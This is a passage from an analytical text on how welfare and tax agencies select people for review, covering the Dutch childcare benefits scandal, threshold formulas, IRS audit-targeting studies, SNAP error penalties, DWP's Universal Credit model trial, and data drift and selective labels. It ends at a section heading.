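Dutch parents pay for childcare themselves and receive an allowance that covers between a third and 96% of the cost, depending on income, up to a maximum hourly rate. In 2005 a general law reorganised the income-related allowances, and the Tax and Customs Administration became responsible for paying them. It lacked the facilities for individual service that UWV had developed, and it relied heavily on automation to pay 7.5 million allowances on time. It paid in advance based on estimated income, so a family whose circumstances changed could owe money. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, had warned of problems in carrying out the law. The law had no hardship clause, which would have let officials make an exception when a rule produced an unreasonable result.

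From the start, the Tax Administration took an all-or-nothing approach to recovery. If parents could not fully justify an allowance, it could reclaim the whole amount, not just the unjustified part. A missing signature or an unreported change in income could be enough. Van Atteveldt and colleagues describe this approach as the officials' own choice. The rule predates the Fraud Act and the Bulgarian affair by years, so the politics of 2013 cannot explain it, though they may help explain how many families officials applied it to.

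Some childminding agencies applied for the allowance on behalf of parents and never asked them for the contribution the law required. One of these agencies, De Appelbloesem, gave grandparents formal contracts so that families could claim for care that had previously been free. Investigators raided the agency in 2009, and a court sentenced its director to eighteen months in prison. The Tax Administration then demanded the money back from the parents, although the agency had not told them about the contribution. In November 2010 the lower house asked the government to recover the money from fraudulent agencies and spare parents who had acted in good faith. The responsible minister replied that this was legally impossible. The Council of State, which also acts as the highest court in such disputes, agreed that the parents had to repay the money.

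In 2013 the Fraud Management Team created a unit, CAF, to look for childcare providers that helped their clients commit fraud. Its eleventh case concerned Dadim, a childminding agency in Eindhoven. A judge had found no fraud there in 2012, and visits to sixteen of its childminders in November 2013 produced no evidence of fraud either. Officials nonetheless classified 317 of its clients as fraudsters in April 2014. Almost all of them had dual citizenship. In many such cases CAF assumed that 80% of the people involved were guilty, an assumption the Tax Administration had no figures to support.

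Under the Tax Administration's standard arrangement, debtors repaid what they could for two years, and officials then treated the rest as uncollectable. Parents whom staff had marked for "deliberate intent or gross negligence" could not use this arrangement, which made their debts worse. An internal memorandum of 2016 recommended giving this mark automatically to anyone with a childcare debt above €3,000, but it is unclear whether staff followed the recommendation.

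The Tax Administration wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud between 2005 and 2019, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The National Ombudsman criticised the Eindhoven case in August 2017. One of the administration's lawyers reported unlawful conduct the same year, but the report had no effect on policy. RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw* began covering the story in September 2018, and the cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

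In October 2019, the Dutch Council of State reversed its position on childcare benefit recoveries. After supporting full repayment for years, it ruled that the Tax Administration could judge case by case whether a recovery was proportionate. For a family with a missing signature, this completely changed what the system did, without requiring a new statute or a new model.

### What the risk models did and what the recovery rule did

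The scandal is a standard example of algorithmic harm. Risk models influenced whose files staff examined, but they did not determine how much a parent had to repay. In the 2024 Tweede Kamer debate, an MP said that the authorities had used nationality and dual nationality as risk indicators without a legal basis. In Eindhoven, the case began when the local government received signals about one agency, and officials then treated the agency's clients as a group.

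A family's expected loss is s × f × L, where s is the chance that officials examine its claim, f is the chance that they then find a fault, and L is the amount they reclaim. Changes to selection and recovery therefore multiply each other's effects. Suppose that each family in a group received €9,000 towards €10,000 of childcare, and that 30% of them can prove only €9,500 of the cost. A proportionate rule reclaims 90% of the missing €500, which is €450, while all-or-nothing recovery reclaims the full €9,000. If a risk model also raises some families' chance of an examination from 2% to 10%, the two changes together raise those families' expected loss from €2.70 to €270.

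| Chance of examination | Expected loss, proportionate recovery | Expected loss, all-or-nothing recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | €2.70 | €54 |
| 10% | €13.50 | €270 |

With these invented figures, the model multiplies the loss by 5 and the recovery rule multiplies it by 20. If the agency had corrected only the model, it would have spread ruinous debts more evenly. If it had only made recovery proportionate, the discrimination would have continued with smaller sums at stake. An average such as €270 also hides the fact that most families lose nothing and a few lose €9,000.

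In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe studied how suspicion moved through the Tax Administration. They used STPA, the system-safety method that other researchers have applied to Rotterdam's model, and found three mechanisms that safety engineers already know from other fields.

One problem was a lack of coordination. Several divisions could enter and update risk signals in the same central database, each by its own standards. Caseworkers could not tell who had entered a signal, changed it or acted on it, and data quality declined as the divisions' procedures diverged.

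A monitoring list of people suspected of fraud or gross negligence created a runaway feedback loop. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average, and during that time a risk model flagged any signal about them and forwarded it to a caseworker. The additional checks gave caseworkers more opportunities to find fraud, or to conclude wrongly that it had occurred. Until 2019 the Tax Administration also trained and tested its risk models on data from the list, so the models learned from suspicions as well as established facts.

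The remaining mechanism was a misunderstanding about a checkbox marked "1x1". By default, it applied to people who had unknowingly submitted a faulty tax return, and it meant the case needed further assessment. Caseworkers at the national debt collection centre thought it meant proven fraud, which ruled out a personal payment plan.

The list and the checkbox are both examples of objective drift. No one had to decide that the Tax Administration should treat suspects as guilty, because ordinary use of the list and the box had much the same effect. Senior officials were also deliberately hardening policy at the time. Because this had similar effects to the drift, the two would have been hard to tell apart from outside. Enbergs and his co-authors do not estimate how many families each mechanism affected. None of their three mechanisms includes the all-or-nothing rule, so their analysis explains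 how suspicion accumulated better than why a small error cost so much.

### Four routes of gradual change

Political scientists such as Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen distinguish several ways an institution can change a great deal without an obvious break. Four are useful here: drift, layering, displacement and conversion. They developed the scheme for laws and welfare states, but it suits decision systems because it separates a rule or tool from how people use it.

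*Drift* in this sense means that the rules stay the same but have new effects because circumstances change. The term *policy drift* distinguishes it from objective drift. In the case of the childcare allowance, parents were still required to pay a contribution, but agencies appeared that never asked for it, and a rule about household payments became a trap for their clients. Unlike objective drift, policy drift can include an explicit decision, namely to leave the rules alone. The minister's answer to parliament in 2010 was such a decision.

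Software projects can go out of date in the same way. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 researchers between March and August 2025 about AI projects for partners such as non-profits, hospitals and government agencies. One participant said the biggest problem was that the environment keeps changing while the software stays the same. Another had worked with a company that turned to generative AI after ChatGPT launched and gave their joint project a lower priority. A third said political pressure and public scrutiny distracted the partner until too little time remained for meaningful progress. Staff turnover also caused problems, because trained users took their knowledge with them when they left.

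These accounts come only from researchers, mostly at universities in richer countries, and their partners might describe the projects differently. Many such projects also never get past development. A non-profit can drop a prototype it loses interest in, but a benefit agency that loses interest in a running system's original aim still has to pay people next month. It may well keep the system and use it for whatever has become more urgent.

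*Layering* means adding new duties or rules to an arrangement that stays in place. Pel's master's thesis, *Ripple Effects of Law Execution Automation in Governmental Systems* (2022), describes it in the Wajong, a Dutch benefit for people who became disabled at a young age. The software applies legal rules and does not learn from data. Drawing on interviews with recipients, insurance doctors and officials, Pel found that politicians tend to respond to incidents by adding exceptions and transitional arrangements. They also amend one law without updating others that affect the same person's income, so an extra payment under one law might count as income under another and reduce a second benefit.

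Each addition may be reasonable, but together they may produce something nobody chose. Pel calls the results "ripple effects". Officials often don't hear of them because they evaluate one law, one organisation or one chain of data at a time. Software developers at the agencies, who may know little about the policy, make some of the normative choices when they turn the rules into code. The Dutch turn to care may also be layering, if new commitments to tailored decisions have been added to a largely intact enforcement regime.

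*Displacement* replaces an old tool or arrangement with a new one. When the Dutch government moved the allowances to the Tax Administration, it hoped to improve service, since there would be a single counter for all allowances and most of the necessary data was already on file. The move also gave the work to an organisation with less capacity for individual attention than UWV. Rotterdam's decision to withdraw its risk model and develop a successor is displacement on a smaller scale. Displacement is usually the easiest route to find in the records, because someone has to approve the replacement. It does not guarantee a new objective, since a new model with the old target variable would still predict the same thing.

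*Conversion* means giving an existing tool a new use. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, found a clear case at a Wisconsin non-profit agency that provides child welfare services under contract to the state. Over two years of fieldwork, Saxena observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 agency workers.

The Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment is a 104-item questionnaire about a child in foster care. Caseworkers complete it with information from the foster parents within 30 days of a placement, and again every six months. Its designers meant it to give everyone involved a structured way to discuss the child's needs and plan care, not to measure or predict anything. The state's child welfare system now also runs the answers through an algorithm that recommends mental health services, sets the level of foster care on a scale from 1 to 5, and calculates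 what the state pays the foster parents.

People came to care most about the payment. Caseworkers raised scores to keep placements going, because good foster homes are scarce and repeated moves harm children, and because they thought the basic rate was too low. Some foster parents pressed for higher scores. One supervisor described people who had been paid $1,500 for a previous child, considered that their standard rate and demanded it again. New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to adjust the answers without raising suspicion. Under the formula, payments also fall as a child's behaviour improves, so foster parents who took a child to therapy and activities could lose income at the next assessment. The scores no longer reliably described children's needs, which the questionnaire was originally meant to measure.

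Saxena and Guha's evidence comes from the staff of one agency. They did not interview foster parents or count the altered scores, so the extent of the practice is unknown. The agency also has another scoring tool, 7ei, which staff use to discuss a child's trauma and follow the case over time. As Saxena and Guha describe it, 7ei does not set payments, and the agency invested heavily in training and meetings to support it. Staff spoke of 7ei far more warmly than of CANS. This suggests that how the CANS scores were used caused more of the trouble than scoring children did, although the training may explain some of the difference.

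*Function creep* overlaps with several of these routes and often consists of conversion or layering in small steps. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops argued in 2021 that it differs from ordinary innovation because people do not sufficiently acknowledge the change as a transformation that needs debate. The "1x1" checkbox fits this description. It began as a prompt for further assessment and became a reason to refuse a payment plan, apparently without anyone announcing the change. The Wisconsin payments are a less certain case, since caseworkers and foster parents know that the money depends on the scores, and critics have a known formula to dispute. A Dutch parent who was refused a payment plan would first have had to discover that two offices read the same box differently.

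## How enforcement priorities change who is selected for review

An agency that wants stricter or more lenient enforcement can keep the same model and change the score at which it begins to review claims. The effect on claimants depends on how many of them have scores between the old threshold and the new one.

### A threshold from two values

Suppose a model gives each claim a probability p that it contains an overpayment. Let L be the value the agency places on catching an overpayment, and h the harm it places on reviewing a correctly paid claimant. A review has probability p of achieving L and probability 1 − p of causing h, so it is worth doing when

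p × L > (1 − p) × h

Adding p × h to both sides gives p × (L + h) > h. The agency should therefore review every claim for which

p > h / (L + h)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of L to h, so the units don't matter. With L = 4 and h = 1, the threshold is 0.20. At that score, the agency expects four unnecessary reviews for each overpayment it catches, and it gives the harm of those four reviews the same weight as the benefit of catching the overpayment.

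A hypothetical agency has 10,000 claims. Its model assigns a probability of 0.40 to 500 of them, 0.15 to another 2,000, and 0.03 to the remaining 7,500.

| Priorities | Threshold | Reviews | Overpayments caught | Correctly paid people under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 4, h = 1 | 0.20 | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| L = 9, h = 1 | 0.10 | 2,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| L = 4, h = 3 | about 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

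The model is the same in all three rows, so every claim keeps the same score and a test of the model's accuracy would give the same result. But raising L from 4 to 9 puts almost seven times as many correctly paid people under review, and raising h from 1 to 3 stops the reviews altogether.

The stricter policy catches 500 of the 725 overpayments in the caseload instead of 200, but it also subjects more correctly paid people to review for each overpayment it finds. That ratio is 1.5 to 1 in the first 500 reviews and 5.7 to 1 in the next 2,000. The other 225 overpayments are scattered among the 7,500 low-scoring claims, which the agency would review only if it valued catching an overpayment at more than 32 times the harm of an unnecessary review.

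The effect also comes in jumps. Nothing changes if L rises from 4 to 5, but another 2,000 people get a letter if it rises from 5 to 6. Real scores are usually spread more evenly than this, but officials can still misjudge the effect of a small adjustment if they don't know how many claims lie just below the threshold.

An agency can act on values of L and h without writing them down. If it reviews claims at p = 0.15, it behaves as if a catch were worth at least 5.7 times the harm of an unnecessary review. Where staffing determines how many claims are reviewed, hiring more reviewers lowers the threshold and raises the implied ratio of L to h, although nobody may have decided that claimants' time and worry matter less.

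The formula makes some strong assumptions. The probabilities have to be right, so that about 15 of every 100 claims scored 0.15 contain an overpayment. Rotterdam's scores probably failed this test, because rule-breakers were heavily over-represented in the training data. The formula also gives every overpayment the same value and every unnecessary review the same harm, although a review that delays the rent is worse than one that takes an afternoon. It also leaves out deterrence, which might justify some reviews that find no overpayment.

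### Aims that no threshold can reach

An agency can review more or fewer people by changing the threshold, but this doesn't change what the model selects for. Carla, the invented Rotterdam recipient with no chance of an overpayment, would rank last, so an agency could select her only by lowering the threshold to zero and reviewing everyone.

Reviewing the lowest-ranked cases first would not help either. A low probability of overpayment usually means that the payment is correct, so the few underpaid people would be hard to find among the many who are paid correctly. To find them, the agency needs a model that predicts underpayment, with new labels from past cases in which someone looked for underpayments and recorded the result. Old review files may be a poor source because their labels reflect the priorities of the time. To find people who never claimed, the agency needs data from outside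 its caseload.

Unmet need is growing in Britain. Unfulfilled eligibility, which DWP removed from its error statistics, rose by about £600 million in 2024-25, according to *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, a statement from parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Many of those affected receive disability benefits and have not told DWP that their condition has worsened. An overpayment model with a more generous threshold would not increase their payments.

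When DWP wanted to help families keep receiving child maintenance, it built a separate model to identify payments at risk of breaking down. The model's target matched the new aim, and DWP gave caseworkers a useful way to act on the results. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* reports DWP's estimate that the project keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears.

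### American tax audits: likelihood or money

The formula gave every overpayment the same value. If L is instead the amount of money at stake, it varies from case to case, and different people rank highest for review. The comparison of these two targets in American tax audits, mentioned earlier, used unusually good data on this effect.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, is partly a welfare agency because it administers the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). The EITC tops up the incomes of low- and moderate-income workers and can give them a refund even if they owe no tax. It has replaced traditional welfare as the country's largest cash safety-net programme. Audits of EITC claimants therefore work much like benefit reviews, and an audit that starts before payment usually freezes the refund.

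*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) uses about 71,900 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. Because the taxpayers were chosen at random, the results show what audits would find among all taxpayers, including people the IRS would never have suspected. The paper trains several models on three quarters of the data and tests them on the rest. Each model selects 0.644% of taxpayers, the average share that the IRS audited in those years.

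| Model | What it predicts | Unpaid tax found per year | Audits that found no substantial error | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | Likelihood of an error | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Likelihood of an error | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | Amount of the error | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The simple model approximates the method the IRS has historically used. A random forest combines many decision trees and can find more complicated patterns. When the random forest predicted the likelihood of an error of more than $200, only 3.5% of the audits it selected would have found nothing. But it concentrated on taxpayers with lower-middle and middle incomes and selected nobody from the highest-earning fifth, although misreporting becomes more common as income rises. Black and colleagues suggest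 that errors at lower incomes are easier to predict, so ranking taxpayers by the certainty of an error puts more lower-income taxpayers near the top.

When the same kind of model predicted the amount of unpaid tax instead, audits shifted towards people with high incomes and found more than three times as much unpaid tax. But out of about 1.1 million audits, the number involving people who had done nothing substantially wrong would rise from roughly 39,000 to roughly 262,000. Whether that is fairer depends on how much harm an unnecessary audit does. It may harm someone with savings and an accountant less than a cleaner waiting for a refund, but Black and colleagues measured only the cost of audits to the IRS, not the harm to taxpayers.

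Fairness constraints worked much less well than changing the target. When the researchers kept the likelihood target and required the random forest to catch non-compliant people at equal rates across income groups, the tax it found fell to $0.7 billion. The constraint was meant to correct the distribution of audits, but the model still prioritized the errors it could predict with the most certainty.

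A budget limit can reverse the shift away from auditing people with low incomes. Instead of fixing the number of audits, the researchers next set a budget of $125 million and selected people by the expected return per dollar of audit cost. Audits of the highest earners cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones, and nearly all the selected taxpayers now had low incomes, whichever model supplied the predictions. Revenue alone could justify this approach, which found $21.1 billion in the simulation when combined with the amount model. But audits of poorer people are cheap partly because the IRS chooses to conduct them by post and treats a missing reply as an admission. An earlier study that Black and colleagues cite found that up to 75% of people in EITC postal audits were found non-compliant because they did not reply, never got the letter or sent too little evidence.

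### Credits or all unpaid tax

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined which kinds of error the IRS looks for, using about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mostly for 2014, along with nearly 72,000 random audits. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and checked their method against self-reported race in other records. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, but this does not explain the whole gap, because a similar disparity exists among people who claim it.

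To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of EITC claimants for audit, matching the actual audit rate. One set of rules targeted overclaimed refundable credits such as the EITC, and the other targeted unpaid tax of any kind. They tried each with a realistic prediction model and with an "oracle", a hypothetical model that predicts every audit result correctly.

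| Selection rule | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual credit overclaims (oracle) | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted unpaid tax of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual unpaid tax of any kind (oracle) | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The disparity reverses when the target changes because each target leads auditors to a different kind of misreporting. A model that looks for credit overclaims often selects people who claimed a child they were not entitled to claim, an error that is more common among Black claimants. Elzayn and colleagues did not investigate why, but they point to lower marriage rates and to rules that stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child. A model that looks for all unpaid tax mostly selects people who run a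 business and hide so much of their income that they appear poor enough for the credit. Those who hide the most are disproportionately not Black.

The model's target mattered in both studies, but different parts of it were decisive. In the income study, it was whether the model predicted the likelihood of unpaid tax or the amount. Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that this choice drives the racial gap, which depended on whether the model counted credits alone or all unpaid tax. An agency that chooses carefully between likelihood and amount could therefore still make the wrong choice about what to count.

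The target does not explain the whole gap, either. Even the oracle for credit overclaims selected Black claimants more often, by 1.1 percentage points, but the actual gap was 2.0 points. Prediction errors may explain some of the difference. For example, the birth records that the IRS uses to check whether a child qualifies are more often missing the father's details when the claimant is Black.

Changing the target would also require more expensive audits. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS an average of $369.70, against $23.09 for other EITC returns. Under the new target, returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% of EITC audits to 93%, and the total cost would rise almost tenfold. The extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but an agency with a fixed number of trained auditors would have to conduct fewer audits for some time.

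These results are much stronger evidence than the Rotterdam tests, because the random audits show who had actually made a mistake. But they are still simulations. The IRS keeps its real selection method confidential, and the study does not model deterrence or differences in how people respond to audits. Elzayn and colleagues still give good reasons to think the target matters in practice. Government documents describe the main EITC selection programme as a search for ineligible credit claims, and simulating that search produced audit rates close to the actual ones.

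### What the IRS did next

IRS Commissioner Werfel acknowledged the disparity in a letter to Senator Wyden in May 2023. That September, the IRS (2023) told Congress that it had changed how its risk scores treat information about where children live and would pilot two other ways of selecting EITC cases. It expected the changes to raise the return on audits and reduce the disparity.

The IRS also cut the number of EITC audits in the 2024 fiscal year and introduced a new scoring model. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes the two pilots. One tests a machine learning model against the existing system for finding ineligible credit claims. The other looks for incorrect business expenses on returns that claim refundable credits, which follows the research more closely.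 The first pilot may be more accurate, but it keeps much of the existing system's target.

The IRS also corrected its use of quotas. According to the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), it had selected a fixed number of cases from incoming returns, while the mix of returns changed during the season because many EITC claimants file early. The quota therefore affected who was audited, regardless of what the model predicted. The IRS now adjusts the selection as returns arrive.

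TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity. The IRS replied that it would use the published disparities as a baseline and that it would be premature to report results before most audits had closed. Both positions are understandable, but without a goal the IRS could call almost any improvement a success.

In 2022 the Treasury directed the IRS not to use new funding to audit more households with incomes below $400,000, and the agency's 2024 plan shifted its focus towards high earners. Congress later reduced that funding, and Accounting Today's *IRS high-income taxpayer audits in doubt after layoffs* describes doubts about whether the shift could continue. The IRS also faces pressure in the other direction, because a 2019 law aims to keep improper payments on high-risk credits below 10%. Accounting Today's *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last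 year* reports that the rate rose from 21.9% to 26.5% in the 2025 fiscal year. An IRS manager can't easily ignore that figure, and the most direct way to lower it is to look for credit overclaims.

### Penalties for food-assistance errors

A 2025 budget law, known as H.R. 1 or the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, made it more valuable for states to catch errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps. States run the programme, but the federal government has paid the full cost of the benefits. Under the law, states with error rates of 6% or more must start to pay a share. According to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026), this starts in October 2027, and states can choose to use their error rate from the 2025 or 2026 fiscal year.

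According to KJZZ (2026), an Arizona broadcaster, the share is 5% of benefits for error rates up to 8%, 10% for rates up to 10%, and 15% above that. Arizona's overpayments of more than 8.6% and underpayments of almost 2.2% together put it in the top band, at an estimated cost of $208 million. The national rate for 2025 was 10.62%, and about 41 states exceeded the limit, according to the Kiowa County Press' *USDA: California owes $1.4 billion because of SNAP errors*.

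There is a reasonable argument for penalties. KIOS's *Influencer, White House welfare fraud claims are distorted* reports that Matt Weidinger of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares states that spend federal money to people who don't wash rental cars. A state that paid none of the benefits had little financial reason to set L high in the formula. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins likewise said that the 2025 error rates prove a severe lack of state accountability.

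The steps, however, give L some odd values. A state that pays out $2 billion in benefits and lowers its error rate from 10.1% to 9.9% would correct $4 million of errors and save $100 million in penalties, or $25 for each dollar of error corrected. A state with the same payout that improves from 9.0% to 8.8% would correct the same amount but save nothing in penalties. Two states with the same model and equally honest claimants could therefore have good financial reasons to choose very different thresholds. Congress also allowed a delay of up to two years for states with particularly high error rates. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* criticises this as unfair to states with better records.

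Unlike Rotterdam's label, the SNAP measure counts underpayments as well as overpayments. But it leaves out people whom a state wrongly turns away, as States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) notes, citing a Brookings Institution analysis. For example, a caseworker may be unsure about an application from a man with irregular earnings. Approving it for the wrong amount may raise the state's error rate, while wrongly rejecting it leaves the rate unchanged, even though he goes without food assistance. This creates an incentive to reject doubtful applications, though it does not prove that caseworkers respond to it. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* argues that a programme cannot be a success if it is accurate but fails to reach people who need it.

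Michigan has begun using an AI case-reading tool under these rules. David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, told state senators in March 2026 that staff could review only a small number of cases by hand. The tool would let the department scan every case before paying and focus on those most likely to contain an error. The department says it tells applicants that their information may go through data matching and review, that eligibility staff remain responsible for all decisions, and that the tool runs in a secure system.

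Knezek also said that households of one or two people produce the most errors, while larger households produce the largest errors in dollars. The tax studies raised the same choice between ranking cases by likelihood of error and ranking them by money. Here, the first approach would presumably send more small households to review, and the second more large families. He then described the selected cases as those "most likely for fraud", although the SNAP error rate does not measure fraud. If staff take a flag to mean likely fraud, they could suspect people who made an honest mistake or whose caseworker did.

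Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told States Newsroom that actual fraud is rare, which makes it hard to train a system to detect it and leads to many false positives and false negatives. She wants proof of testing before the tool is used on real cases, and reviewers who know its limits. Michigan has reason to be careful because its automated unemployment system wrongly accused many people of fraud after 2013.

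Other states are making similar purchases. In Nevada, the software company SAS is supplying a tool that will keep learning from new cases and is supposed to hold the error rate below the federal limit. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports advocates' warnings that there is little evidence of safeguards, and Marketplace, introducing an investigation by Proof News, describes the systems as untested. The law also raises the states' share of administrative costs from 50% to 75%. Caseworkers' time and errors therefore become more expensive to states at the same time, which makes software more attractive whether or not it works better.

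States can also reduce errors without selecting anyone for review. Government Executive (2026) describes a tool that answers caseworkers' questions about SNAP rules, cites its sources, and leaves eligibility decisions to the caseworkers. *Nonprofit playbook looks to help SNAP leaders manage payment error rates* (Route Fifty, 2026) covers a playbook by the nonprofit U.S. Digital Response, which recommends systems that make mistakes harder to make. With fewer errors at the start, a state has less need to trade overpayments against unnecessary reviews.

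### The Universal Credit trial

DWP is testing a machine-learning model to select Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, the programme that selected the invented claimant Maria using simple rules. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency*, DWP says that the model only helps to choose cases and that staff will always decide the outcome. DWP credits the review programme with saving £1.7 billion so far. Dame Sarah Healey, DWP's permanent secretary, said that the trial would follow existing safeguards and equality standards and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly.

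The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objects that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from abroad. It also says only 21% of reviews find a payment error. By the formula, a programme with that average is worthwhile only if the benefit of finding an error is at least 3.8 times the harm of reviewing a correctly paid person. DWP might well defend that ratio, especially since some reviews help claimants by finding underpayments.

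The low hit rate is also an argument for trying the model. Suppose it found errors in 31.5% of the claims it selected, up from 21% now. The trial could then be a technical success, but its effect on correctly paid people would depend on how DWP used the improvement. For every 100,000 reviews, DWP now finds 21,000 errors and reviews 79,000 people who were paid correctly. It could find the same number of errors with about 67,000 reviews, which would reduce the number of correctly paid people reviewed to about 46,000. If it kept to 100,000 reviews, it would find 31,500 errors, and 68,500 correctly paid people would still have to provide documents. If it expanded to 150,000 reviews and the hit rate held up, more than 100,000 correctly paid people would have to do so.

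Government policy currently favours the larger programmes. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* announces a goal of saving £14.6 billion over five years from fraud, error and debt, the first order for banks to flag accounts that may break benefit rules, and 2,000 more anti-fraud specialists in job centres. Savings targets don't count the time and worry of people who were paid correctly. Used alone, such a target therefore sets h to zero. The threshold is then also zero, and only the number of staff limits how many people DWP reviews. DWP's support for vulnerable claimants can make each review less harmful, but it does not change what the savings figure counts.

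Claimants will find it hard to tell which direction the trial takes, because DWP keeps some of the model's criteria confidential to stop people from evading checks. DWP could protect those criteria and still publish the target variable, the threshold and the share of selected people who were being paid correctly. The target variable matters because officials also make mistakes. The Public Accounts Committee found that official errors caused £1 billion of overpayments and £1.2 billion of underpayments in 2024-25, while DWP's work on root causes had concentrated on claimants' errors. A selection model could detect both kinds of error, but only if DWP trains it on both.

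## How changing data alter what the system pursues

Changes in the data can change what a system does even if the agency keeps the same target variable and threshold. New groups of people claim, the rules they follow change, past reviews become training data, and other agencies send records. Statisticians describe these changes using X for what the agency records about a claim, such as occupation and household size, and Y for the outcome that the model predicts, such as an overpayment.

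### Three changes that can look alike

Suppose 10% of an agency's claimants are self-employed. Overpayments occur in 20% of their claims and in 5% of everyone else's, so the overall rate is 6.5%.

In a recession, the self-employed share of claimants rises to 30%. This changes the mix of claimants, written P(X), and raises the overall rate of overpayment to 9.5%. But a model that gives self-employed claims a 20% risk and other claims a 5% risk is still right about both groups. If the number of reviews is fixed, a larger share of them will go to self-employed people.

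Now suppose the mix stays the same, but the agency makes self-employed people report their earnings monthly instead of yearly. The share of their claims containing mistakes rises from 20% to 30%. This is concept drift, a change in P(Y|X), the chance of the outcome given the recorded facts. The old model now underestimates the risk for every self-employed claimant.

Finally, suppose the agency starts to record an overpayment whenever someone fails to send evidence within a month. Claimants behave as they did before, but Y has a new definition. A model trained on the new labels will learn to identify people who struggle with paperwork, including some who are in hospital or read poorly. The new definition changes the model's objective, whereas changes in P(X) and P(Y|X) affect how well the model meets its existing one.

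| What changes | What an agency needs in order to notice | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of claimants | Old and new claim records | Traits it does not record |
| Relation between records and outcome | Recent review results, ideally from randomly chosen claims | Changes among people it rarely reviews |
| Definition of the outcome | The instructions and habits by which staff label cases | The whole change, if it checks only accuracy |

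Standard monitoring compares new inputs with the training data, and predictions with results. It can detect a change in the mix of claims within days, but concept drift takes longer because claims must be reviewed first. A new definition may first appear as a drop in accuracy, which a data team could easily mistake for concept drift and fix by retraining the model. Accuracy then recovers, and the model pursues the new aim. If staff change their labelling habits gradually, accuracy may not drop noticeably.

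### Labels exist only where someone looked

An agency usually learns the truth only about the claims it reviews, a problem researchers call *selective labels*. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses Y* for the true outcome and D for an earlier decision. The data contain Y* only when D = 1, which in a benefit agency means that someone reviewed the claim.

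A model trained on cases with recorded outcomes estimates something narrower than its users may think. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that such a model estimates how likely an outcome is for people whom a human already considered likely to have it. The standard example is bail, where a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the same problem wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. In child welfare, *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) reports that agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only in cases they chose to investigate.

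How an agency records unreviewed claims can matter as much as the reviews themselves. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 self-employed and 1,000 employed claimants, 10% of each group have been overpaid. During a campaign against undeclared earnings, the agency reviews 500 self-employed and 50 employed claimants, chosen at random within each group, and finds 50 overpayments among the self-employed and 5 among the employed. If the data team then treats every unreviewed claim as correct, the apparent overpayment rates are 5% and 0.5%, and a new model trained on these data will rate the self-employed as ten times as risky.

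Leaving out the unreviewed claims gives the correct rate here, 10% for both groups, but only because the agency selected claims for review at random. If all 50 reviews of employed people had followed up tips and 20 had found an overpayment, their apparent rate would be 40%, and the model would overestimate their risk instead of underestimating it. In both cases the retrained model reproduces the priorities of the people who chose the earlier reviews, even if the agency has since dropped those priorities. Rotterdam's training data mixed several such selection methods.

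Statistical corrections offer limited help. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible answers for cases where decision-makers noticed something that the records don't contain, such as a claimant hesitating on the phone. Getting a single answer requires two of the assumptions that looked doubtful for counterfactual prediction in Rotterdam: that the records leave out nothing important, and that everyone had some chance of selection. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* gives a reason to doubt the second assumption, which is that experts who agree with each other may never select certain kinds of people.

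### Two districts with the same error rate

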